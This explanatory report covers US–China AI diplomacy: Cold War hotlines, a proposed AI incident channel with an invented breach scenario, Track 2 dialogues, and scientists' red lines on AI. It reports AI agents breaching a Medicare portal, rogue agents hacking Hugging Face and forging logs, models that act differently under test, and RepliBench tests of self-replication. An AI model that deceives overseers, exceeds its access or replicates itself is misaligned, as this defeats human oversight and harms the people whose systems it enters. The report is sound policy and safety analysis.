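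American and Soviet leaders first used their hotline in a crisis in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the scene to investigate. Otherwise, Soviet commanders could have mistaken the flights for an intervention in the war. An AI alert would similarly explain an alarming event before the other side guesses at its meaning. A text from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) warns that a rival could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for intentional escalation.

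The hotline between Washington and Moscow did not oblige either side to use it. In 1971, the two governments agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The United States and China have a channel for AI, at least on paper, but no similar duty to notify each other of incidents.

The United States and China set up a line between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defense ministries in 2008. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed on a third arrangement, for cybercrime. Each government promised timely responses to the other's requests for help, ministers would review the quality of the responses, and a hotline would handle requests that stalled. The ministers' group met three times by the end of 2016, and a successor met in October 2017 and then lapsed. The review of response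 times is worth copying, because ministers would have to explain slow answers. But the hotline was attached to a dialogue that stopped meeting, and the same could happen to the AI channel if the SI Dialogue lapses.

### When nobody answered

On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for eleven days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but he and his staff spent about twelve hours trying to reach someone with authority. The usual explanation is that no Chinese official could speak until the leadership had agreed on what had happened, and the leadership relied on a local military report that blamed the Americans.

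In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China's defense ministry declined and later said that the American action had not created a "proper atmosphere" for dialogue. The two countries' defense ministers did not hold a call until April 2024. Even before the balloon incident, Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, had complained that calls on the hotline rang for hours in an empty room.

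Some Chinese officials are wary of crisis lines in general. They have argued that these lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, so a reliable one could encourage the patrols that Beijing wants to stop. American officials answer that accidents will happen whether or not the patrols are justified.

An AI channel may work better than these cases suggest. In 2001 and 2023, the caller wanted to discuss an event for which each country blamed the other. A government that calls to report a fault in its own country's AI system is offering information the other side badly wants, so the other side has a strong reason to answer. The call is harder when the victim of an attack asks whether it came from an American or Chinese AI agent. The official who answers may not know, and may fear that any answer will sound like a confession. The channel needs rules mainly for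 this second kind of call.

### The parts of a working channel

An incident channel would need at least seven things.

1. A definition and a threshold. Damage is a poor measure, because a harmless break-in can look like preparation for war. A better rule would require an alert whenever an AI system enters or disrupts an important system in the other country without permission and the victim might take it for a deliberate attack. The governments would also have to decide whether to include crimes committed with AI, stolen models and dangerous abilities that a company discovers in testing.

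2. A named contact on each side. This should be a permanent office with staff on duty day and night, so that it outlasts a change of administration, as the Geneva channel did not. The Treasury negotiated the new line but is an odd place to answer it at 4 a.m. The State Department already has a center that has exchanged arms control notices with Moscow since 1988. China might choose its Cyberspace Administration, provided that the duty officer could wake someone with power to act.

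3. A way to authenticate messages. AI can now imitate an official's voice, so a telephone call proves little. The 1963 line encrypted its text with random keys on paper tape, which each government delivered through its embassy and used only once. That method is clumsy, but no advance in mathematics can break it if the keys stay secret.

4. A minimum content for the first alert. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident of 1986 until Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation two days later. A convention adopted that autumn, which both the United States and China joined, requires a state to report the time, place and nature of a nuclear accident that could affect its neighbors, along with its likely cause and development. An AI alert could follow that list and add whether the system is still running.

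5. A duty to acknowledge. The receiving office would confirm within, say, thirty minutes that it had the message, without accepting anything in it. This lets a duty officer respond before the leadership has agreed on a position, which was the obstacle in 2001. Regular test messages would show whether anyone was there.

6. Follow-up. The first alert will contain mistakes, so each message should say when the next will come. The two offices also need a way to close a case, or old incidents will pile up as grievances.

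7. Rules on secrecy. The victim's engineers need enough detail to repair their system, which means the receiving government has to pass some of it on. But if it publishes an alert to embarrass the sender, it will probably not get another. The governments would have to agree on who may see a message and when either of them may make it public.

### Companies know first

In the Cold War cases, armed forces operated the equipment and reported to their own governments. An AI incident will often begin inside a company, and the government must learn of it before it can tell the other government over a hotline.

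In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* noted. The portal held data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*), a delay of at least two months even though Australia and the United States are on friendly terms. The delay could include the time OpenAI took to notice the breach, understand it and decide to tell someone. A channel between governments would not shorten any of these steps, because it can help only after the company has told a government.

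The case also shows why a threshold based on damage would fail. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A breach with minor effects might not count as a national security matter, but the same breach of a Chinese portal by an American agent could cause a diplomatic crisis.

A company will not always know what its agents have done. Chen reported that nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July and forged logs to hide what they had done. OpenAI and outside researchers described the episode only in late August. A company relying on such logs could send an inaccurate alert in good faith, so an alert should separate what the company has confirmed from what the agent's own records show.

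Companies have reasons to delay reporting an incident even when they know about it, because a report can bring lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity, and the first facts are usually incomplete. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to a state office, or twenty-four hours if lives are in immediate danger. If an AI agent broke into a computer system abroad but injured nobody, the incident might not meet the law's definition. China requires victims of serious cyberattacks to report them to the authorities within one to four hours, depending on the type of organization. Beijing could therefore learn of an attack on a Chinese system well before Washington learned that an American AI agent was responsible.

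According to one of Chen's sources, the United States suggested before the September talks that American and Chinese AI companies "police themselves" and share information to prevent attacks. This could be faster than going through two governments, and engineers would understand each other's reports. But a company free to choose what to share would probably leave out its most embarrassing cases. A reporting deadline, perhaps with some legal protection for companies that meet it, would make the channel more useful than voluntary sharing would.

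Even a deadline would not cover open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight. If someone in a third country used one to attack an American hospital, the Chinese developer would have no logs and might first hear of the attack in the news. The governments would have to decide whether China should report such an incident or only help investigate it.

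### An example, hour by hour

In this invented case, an American company is testing an unreleased agent's hacking skills on a practice network. The engineers believe the network is isolated from the internet, but a wrong setting has left it connected. The test begins at 3 a.m. in California, which is 6 p.m. in Beijing.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent, looking for its practice target, enters a real health insurance portal run by a Chinese province |
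| 2 | The portal's staff see someone at an American internet address copying records, and report an attack |
| 5 | A company engineer arrives at work, notices the outside traffic, stops the agent and saves its logs |
| 7 | The company confirms what the agent entered and calls the American contact office |
| 9 | The duty officer decides that the case meets the threshold and asks other agencies whether any of them was involved |
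| 10 | The United States sends the first alert; it is 4 a.m. in Beijing |
| 10½ | The Chinese office acknowledges the alert and gives the case a number |
| 14 | China asks whether the agent left any software behind and whether copies of it are still running |
| 24 | The United States answers, corrects two times in its first alert and lists the files that the agent copied |
| 72 | The company's technical report goes to the portal's engineers through the two offices |
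| Day 30 | Both offices close the case or record what they still dispute |

The first alert could be very short: "At about 6 p.m. Beijing time, an AI agent that a US company was testing entered a provincial health insurance portal in China. No US government body directed it. The company stopped the agent at 11 p.m. The agent may have copied records. We will send the next message within fourteen hours." The name of the model and the method of entry could come in a later message.

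The dangerous period is between hours 2 and 10, when Chinese officials know of an attack from the United States but have no explanation. They might disconnect other systems, blame Washington publicly or prepare a response. If they asked through the channel at hour 3, the American office would know nothing, because the company would not have noticed the breach. The office could still truthfully say that it was checking and would report back by a stated time. Most of the eight hours pass before the company notices and understands the breach, so better monitoring of the test would save more time than a faster channel.

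The duty officer's hardest task, at hour 9, is to say that nobody in government directed this agent without claiming that no American agency has ever entered the system. An American intelligence agency might be secretly working inside the same portal, and it would not want the channel to reveal that. If the officer made that claim and Chinese investigators later found American spy software there, they would probably doubt the whole alert.

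### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says the companies told the American government first, and it withholds the methods and the names of the algorithms. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have said whether the United States alerted China, through the incident channel or otherwise.

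It is debatable whether this was an incident. Nobody had broken into anything, and both companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. But Chinese networks use many of the same algorithms as the rest of the world, and Chinese officials had to wonder what American agencies could now read. A detailed alert would have given a rival the means of attack, while a vague one advising China to hurry its move to newer standards would have added little to the companies' public statement. The channel is better suited to events that both governments want to contain than to a discovery that one of them could exploit.

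### Could a government use the line to mislead or spy?

A government could launch a cyberattack and then report that a company's AI agent had escaped. It could also send a false alert and watch which systems the other side rushed to protect. Even honest alerts reveal what a country's models can do and how quickly its monitors detect incidents. American officials have particular reason to worry about describing software flaws. Chinese law requires companies to report new flaws in their products to the government within forty-eight hours, and American analysts suspect that Chinese intelligence services use the reports.

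Defenders of hotlines reply that an alert is only a claim, and the receiver can keep its defenses up while checking it. A break-in leaves evidence on the victim's own machines, including times, addresses and the commands the intruder used. A false story about an escaped agent would have to match that evidence, and a government caught lying would not be believed the next time it sent an alert, perhaps when it badly needed to be. This argument is convincing for repeated small incidents but weaker for a single large attack, where the attacker might accept losing the channel, so neither military should delay its defenses because of a reassuring message.

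The intelligence problem is harder to remove, but limiting what an alert contains reduces it. The first alert does not need to explain how the agent got in. If the agent used an unknown flaw in common software, the company can tell the software's maker, who can fix it for everyone. The alert can advise the victim to disconnect the affected server until the fix is ready. The sender still reveals some information, but the victim's own investigators would probably find much of it.

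Governments have lied through private channels before. In the autumn of 1962 Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer who passed messages between Khrushchev and the Kennedy brothers, assured the Kennedys that the Soviet weapons going to Cuba were purely defensive. He may have believed it. American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles there that October, and the Kennedy administration agreed to set up a hotline with Moscow eight months later.

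## What do the unofficial dialogues among security experts do?

Unofficial groups of American and Chinese security experts were simulating AI incidents in tabletop exercises years before the two governments agreed on a channel for such incidents. They also compare what each side means by words like "autonomous", write papers on limits for military AI, and brief officials at home. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run the best documented group since October 2019. Some of those involved believe it helped bring about the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. The published record shows that the group reached the idea before the presidents announced it, but not that the group caused the announcement.

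### Who runs the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, and who attends

Members of both teams described how the dialogue between Brookings and CISS began in a public discussion, Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, recalled that after a session on AI at a Tsinghua conference in July 2019, Brookings staff asked Fu Ying, the center's chair, whether the two institutions could start a dialogue. They held the first round that October. Chris Meserole, who helped launch it on the American side, said people in both capitals talked a lot about an arms race, but the two sides communicated little. He also thought that rules for nuclear weapons had emerged between the United States and the Soviet Union before spreading to other countries, and hoped rules for AI might do the same.

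The Berggruen Institute and Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation have paid for the meetings. More than twenty people joined the fifth round by video in October 2021, and over forty attended the fourteenth in Munich in February 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026).

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief for part of the Biden administration, leads the American team. Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024) lists among the Chinese team two retired senior colonels from the military's National Defense University, a specialist in military law and an engineer who studies how people work with machines. Another member came from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that Western analysts link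 to China's civilian intelligence ministry. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". If any of them held a government post, the dialogue would be closer to Track 1.5 than its name suggests.

### How a session runs

The teams usually meet in a third country. Recent rounds have taken place in Munich, Bali and Dubai, and the February 2025 round in Munich coincided with the city's annual security conference. Before the early rounds, the teams exchanged memos. Meserole thought the most useful were about how AI systems fail. If each country believes the other doesn't understand these failures, it may assume its rival will deploy unsafe weapons, and may then cut corners itself to keep up. Evidence that the other side's experts know the dangers weakens that reason to cut corners, though it doesn't show that the other side's generals listen to those experts.

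The formal sessions cover terms, scenarios and policy, and the members also talk over dinner. Meserole said the relationships they formed in person kept the dialogue going when the pandemic forced it online. The teams published nothing about their work for the first few years, and their summaries of recent rounds list the subjects but not who argued what. Many Track 2 meetings use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not identify the speaker. The rule protects a Chinese scholar who doubts an official position, but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much the two sides agreed.

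Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution designs many of the scenarios. She began with short hypothetical cases, such as an AI-enabled weapon firing by accident, and included nuclear use from the start. She wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to stop an accident from escalating. The two sides also took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed what each feared most.

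Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist who took part, recalled that almost everyone insisted on keeping humans in control. This is encouraging but not surprising, because Schneider's scenarios involve accidents that neither side wants, which gives players good reason to cooperate. Players also don't face the public anger that real leaders would face if a pilot died.

DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes an exercise that a separate Track 2 group ran with two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. One country's weapon hits the other's aircraft and kills the pilot, and the first country tries to prove that its algorithm was at fault. The players concluded that in a tense relationship nobody would believe it unless it had already done extensive work on safety standards and transparency. An American participant said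 the exercise persuaded the Chinese side that broad principles were not enough. In a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested that 75 percent safety would do and asked whether the result would be "one dead American". The American who told the story thought the official might have been joking.

Results reach American officials mostly through personal contacts. Before the Thailand meeting in May 2024, the American team met Pentagon officials who worked on policy and emerging technology, and planned to see them again afterward. Former officials also talk to old colleagues "over a beer", the American participant said. The Chinese route is less visible, but the participant assumed that somebody at every meeting was collecting information for Chinese intelligence, and did not mind because an intelligence report would deliver the American message faster.

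### Two glossaries instead of one

Early on, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams found that they used the same words differently. By February 2023 Tsinghua had proposed 64 terms for a glossary and Brookings 42, and the teams had agreed on how to interpret 25. On 30 August 2024 they published two parallel lists, one by each team. The American list, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), gained nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026. None of its definitions is official. Forrest called the result a "common glossary", but Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) noted more than a year later that the two sides had still not finalized one they both agreed on.

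Definitions can decide what an agreement covers. The American list uses Pentagon policy's definition of an autonomous weapon: one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if a person can override it. In a 2018 paper for UN weapons talks, China defined *lethal* autonomous weapons much more narrowly, as weapons that, among other things, involve no human at any stage and cannot be stopped once started. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so both governments could endorse a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and China might give up nothing under its own definition. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who took part in the Thailand meeting, said his group had talked past each other on this subject until both sides put their definitions in writing.

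The American list defines a catastrophic risk as one that would permanently harm at least a fifth of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. An attack that killed a million Americans might not meet this definition. Translation is also difficult because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security".

Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who worked on the terms, argued that the point was to learn why the definitions differed, not just to reconcile them. That is useful to the experts taking part, but an official drafting an agreement would still have to reconcile the two lists. The teams were also slow, and in February 2026 they were still clarifying terms related to "loss of control", a phrase the governments may need for their incident channel.

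### Papers on limits for military AI

In April 2024 Brookings summarized what the two teams had agreed on so far. Weapons that use AI should comply with international law, including the rules that soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. These weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight, and humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The first two points apply existing law and official language to a new technology, and each military can decide for itself what oversight is "appropriate".

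A later paper by members of both teams is more open about their differences. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides a crisis involving military AI into four phases: a technical failure or a government decision starts it, the system acts, the action causes harm, and the injured country responds. She asks which dangers the two countries should deal with first. They could rank them by risk (probability times severity), but nobody has the data to estimate the probabilities. They could also count the ways each kind of system might cause a crisis, or start with the systems closest to deployment. Sisson does not think any of these methods is clearly best.

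Kahl replied that the two militaries could notify each other of exercises that use AI, require a person to authorize any use of weapons in routine encounters at sea or in the air, and promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command. He warned that inspectors cannot easily tell a drone that uses AI from one that does not, or military software from civilian software. Inspections thorough enough to tell the difference could expose military secrets.

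Sun Chenghao of CISS also proposed advance notice, though of deployments, as well as joint crisis simulations. He pointed out that a human who formally approves a machine's decision may have little real chance to intervene. Xiao focused more on politics, arguing that the two countries first had to rebuild basic trust and that American technology restrictions had made this harder. Kahl and Sun proposed nearly the same practical step, but for the reasons Xiao gave, Beijing might not take it.

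The most detailed text comes from another group, which included Indian and European experts as well as Americans and Chinese. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, summarizes 22 practices that the group completed after nearly two years of work. INHR, a non-governmental organization, published the full paper. This is probably the text that Shanahan's group took to Thailand, since both deal with testing and with how a military should investigate accidents.

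The paper advises militaries to test a system in conditions close to those of real use, keep testing it after deployment, and look for errors that could be catastrophic in strategic command systems. It is vague on the harder political questions, probably because the experts disagreed. It says only that governments "should consider" which practices might become binding and what role the UN should have.

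### Did the dialogue lead to the Lima statement?

Brookings published the two teams' shared view on nuclear decisions seven months before Biden and Xi affirmed nearly the same principle in Lima. In January 2025 Kahl said the members were proud that the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest went further and said the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary".

Forrest's version is unlikely. The glossaries appeared only eleven weeks before the Lima meeting, and the American one has no entry for nuclear command. According to Sullivan, the governments negotiated for more than a year, and CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) also attributes the statement to "a year of grinding diplomacy". Work on the statement therefore began before Brookings published anything about nuclear decisions, though the two teams may have privately reached their view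 much earlier. The US government had already made a broader promise with Britain and France in 2022, so the American team did not invent the principle.

More plausibly, the dialogue made the principle easier for China to accept. Chinese experts with links to the state had discussed it in private and could tell officials that it was not a trick. But their agreement was not enough to persuade the government, since China declined to endorse similar wording in Seoul two months before Lima. No public document appears to trace the Lima text to an unofficial meeting.

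An anonymous participant in the Thailand talks made a similar claim about Woodside, telling DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been on the presidents' list of results without Track 2. The talks may have helped, since officials need to feel comfortable with a technical subject before they recommend it to a president. But AI might have made the list anyway, because ChatGPT had already made it a political issue everywhere and China had attended a British summit on AI safety two weeks before Woodside. The Pentagon briefings show that Track 2 participants had access to officials, but their influence on what officials did is harder to establish.

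### The other dialogues

AI companies joined the unofficial talks in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere sent people to two meetings in Geneva that July and October, where they met experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state institutions. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics*, citing the Financial Times, reports that participants discussed the risks of AI and encouraged investment in safety research. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organization that specializes in conflict regions such as the Middle East, convened the meetings.

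The Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. Their absence limited the meetings because the Chinese participants could not speak for the companies building China's models, while the North American participants could explain how their own companies tested models.

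Baidu did join a different dialogue, which the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) convenes for the Chinese side. The Chinese delegation in February 2025 included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, according to CPIFA's *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025). Tencent News (2025), which carried the same announcement, lists a Baidu senior vice president among the other members. It names Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, as the American co-chairs. The only published result was that both sides thought AI governance important and were willing to keep talking.

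The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations publishes much more. The consensus text from its October 2025 dialogue in Beijing asks both countries to agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centers or critical infrastructure. It also calls for leading AI companies and safety experts to discuss loss of control over AI, and for government talks on compatible ways of testing models. Just over a year later, Treasury Secretary Bessent said at a committee dinner that he expected the governments to exchange good practices for testing. He may have taken the idea from the dialogue, or his staff may have chosen a theme that would please the audience.

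The text also reflects some participants' commercial interests. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of China's semiconductor industry association, and the group asked for a clearer process for removing companies from export control lists.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment also convenes US–China Track 2 talks. Asia Society takes part in a Track 1.5 dialogue that began in 2023. The dialogue's third meeting, in Beijing in August 2026, included Chinese government agencies and had AI on its agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

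A column in Jewish World Review reported a dozen Track 1.5 and Track 2 discussions on AI between Chinese and Western groups since 2023, without explaining the count. If the figure refers to individual meetings, it is too low. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue held six rounds between February 2024 and February 2026. The two Geneva meetings, the Thailand meeting, the CPIFA meeting of February 2025 and the National Committee's rounds of 2024 and 2025 bring the total to twelve, and the scientists' own meetings would add to that. The author may have been counting series of talks instead.

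### Access, money and travel

Many of the Chinese participants work for state institutions or used to hold state office, so Americans often cannot tell whether they are hearing a personal opinion or a government message. Chinese experts also take a risk if they go beyond the official line. But these ties make the meetings worth attending, because a retired colonel, for example, knows what the military would refuse to discuss. A Chinese scholar without such connections might speak more freely but would have less chance of influencing policy.

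The American participants, by contrast, have limited access to their government. Kahl served under Biden, and Hass and Edelman served under Barack Obama. Informally briefing former colleagues works only while those colleagues are in office, and many no longer were after January 2025. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began during Trump's first term, so it can meet without a friendly administration, but officials are then less likely to listen to its participants.

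The groups also overlap. People from Tsinghua have taken part in the Shaikh Group meetings, the CPIFA dialogue and the dialogue with Brookings. Xiao is a vice dean of the Tsinghua institute led by Xue Lan, who was in the CPIFA delegation. Familiarity makes frank conversation easier. But if the same few people agree in three dialogues, those are not three independent signs that the countries agree.

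Money is another weak point. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has relied on two foundations, and it could quickly run short if either lost interest.

Travel has become harder too. Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that researchers from the two countries had fewer and fewer chances to meet. She wanted them to be able to attend a technical discussion without fearing that it would make later travel difficult or harm their employers. The National Committee's participants asked the United States to make it easier for Chinese scholars in AI and semiconductors to get conference visas. American engineers also worry about US export rules, under which telling a foreign citizen about controlled technology can count as exporting it.

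What participants disclose can be dangerous even when it is legal. *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, warned that such talks could reveal what a country's most dangerous AI systems can do. For example, participants discussing how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons may have to describe what it got right. Written agendas and limits on technical detail reduce this risk, but they also exclude some of the most useful information.

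### What the groups did in 2025 and 2026

When official talks on AI stopped in 2025, the unofficial ones continued. In February the Brookings and Tsinghua teams proposed twenty terms for AI risks and defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). In October the National Committee's participants described Track 2 as often "the only functioning venue for substantive exchange" on increasingly complex issues. The participants had an interest in believing this, but there were few other US–China talks on AI.

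The thirteenth Brookings–Tsinghua round, in Dubai that November, included exercises on non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) reported that the teams also discussed AI and nuclear weapons, building on what the presidents had agreed in Lima. The Biden administration, which made that agreement, had left office ten months earlier.

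By then the dialogue had partly shifted from weapons to the dangers of very capable AI. In January 2025 Hass had said that the Chinese members seemed more skeptical than the Americans about artificial general intelligence, which fits Sullivan's impression of the officials in Geneva. Lu doubted that current methods would lead to it, though Xiao said Chinese experts disagreed fiercely among themselves. In June 2026, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Lu called artificial general intelligence an issue of "paramount strategic importance". He may still have doubted the current methods, but the Americans were no longer the only ones who wanted to raise the subject.

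On 3 September 2026, Xiao proposed that agencies in the two countries name emergency contacts for AI incidents. Just over three weeks later, the governments announced their incident channel. As with Lima, the timing is weak evidence that the proposal led to the channel, because American officials had been discussing such a line since before the May summit.

After official talks resumed, experts began suggesting how to use them. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which the governments would start by sharing limited information about incidents, some of it already public. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of Carnegie suggested technical exchanges on how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Former officials and security scholars can put that problem on an agenda,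 but solving it requires people who build and study the models.

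## What have American and Chinese scientists agreed on AI safety?

Leading AI scientists from China and the West have signed five joint statements since October 2023, at meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They agreed that AI could threaten humanity's existence, named five red lines that no system should cross, and asked governments to enforce them. A government-backed laboratory in Shanghai now tests models against a similar list, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has adopted the scientists' red lines.

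### Who runs the dialogues and who signs

Four professors convened the first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of Baidu. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who helped develop the meeting, later founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. FAR.AI, a Californian research non-profit, housed the forum until it became independent, as the non-profit announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

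The dialogues also include people from outside the US and China. Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who signed from the second meeting on, both work in Canada, and other signers come from Britain and Singapore. The Chinese signers include Fu Ying and Xue Lan, who also take part in policy dialogues. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists a few signers from companies. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and an Anthropic researcher signed in Venice and Shanghai. Nobody signed any of the first four statements as an employee of OpenAI, Google or Meta.

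The participants write each statement during the meeting. In Venice they spent the first half of the program writing it, then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In London they drafted and signed the statement within three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). IDAIS publishes the final text and the signatories' names but no drafts, so outsiders can't see which demands the group dropped to get people to sign. Some attendees don't sign. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the Shanghai dialogue but isn't on the published list, though two of his researchers are.

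### How the demands changed

| Meeting | Main worry | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier models | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, shutdown of any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Misuse and loss of control as AI nears human intelligence | Five named red lines, with access to world markets tied to compliance |
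| Venice, September 2024 | A catastrophe that could come at any time | Emergency agreements, proof of safety before release, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI systems | Safety checks by developers, verifiable limits on behavior, research on systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Terrorists and criminals using AI for cyber or biological attacks | Testing and delayed release under a legal compact, access controls, screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

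The scientists at Ditchley Park asked for red lines but didn't name any. They published their text in English and Chinese just before a British summit on AI safety, and CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) prints both versions. The wording differs slightly. In the English version, developers should show "to regulators' satisfaction" that a system will not cross the lines, while in the Chinese version they must do so to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds more like a license.

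By the Shanghai meeting, the signers were describing a present danger, writing that some existing systems already showed a "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted this change of tone. Early in 2026, Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several of these concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

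The London meeting opened ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos, and its statement was mostly about misuse. The signers expected that within a year, people with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the full text in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The text mentions loss of control only as a future risk and does not use the phrase "red line".

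This brought the scientists' concerns closer to what the two governments already feared. In May Bessent said the government talks would aim to keep powerful models from "non-state actors", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Mythos probably prompted both his remark and the London text. The narrower focus may make the scientists' advice easier to use, but it leaves out the danger that officials had disagreed about in Geneva.

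The scientists also became less specific about funding. At Ditchley Park and in Beijing, they wanted developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Venice, they asked for international funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of research spending. In London, they asked only for sustained government funding.

### The five Beijing red lines

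IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the five lines.

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself without a human's explicit approval and help. This includes building a different system that is as capable or more so.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence "unduly".
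- **Help with weapons.** No system should make people substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, an attack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines.

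Enforcing the other lines depends on the one on deception, because a model that can hide its abilities could pass every other test. The word "unduly," in the line on gaining power, is the vaguest on the list. An agent that rents extra computing capacity to finish a job has gained some power, and the signers did not explain how much would be too much.

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an *ability*, even if the model never uses it, so a developer could comply only by keeping its models weaker. In Shanghai, the signers instead called for red lines on actions that AI must never take. A company could then keep a capable model as long as it didn't take those actions, but testers would have to predict what the model would do outside the laboratory.

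### Has a model crossed the replication line?

To spread without human help, a model would have to obtain money, computing power and its own weights (the trained parameters), install and run the weights on another machine, and keep the copy running when people tried to remove it. A tester would need to test each step against realistic security and check that no human had helped.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests these steps separately with a set of tasks called RepliBench. Its researchers reason that a model that can't do all of the tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all might still fail to replicate. In the third quarter of 2025, UK AISI found that the five best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves elsewhere and stay there.

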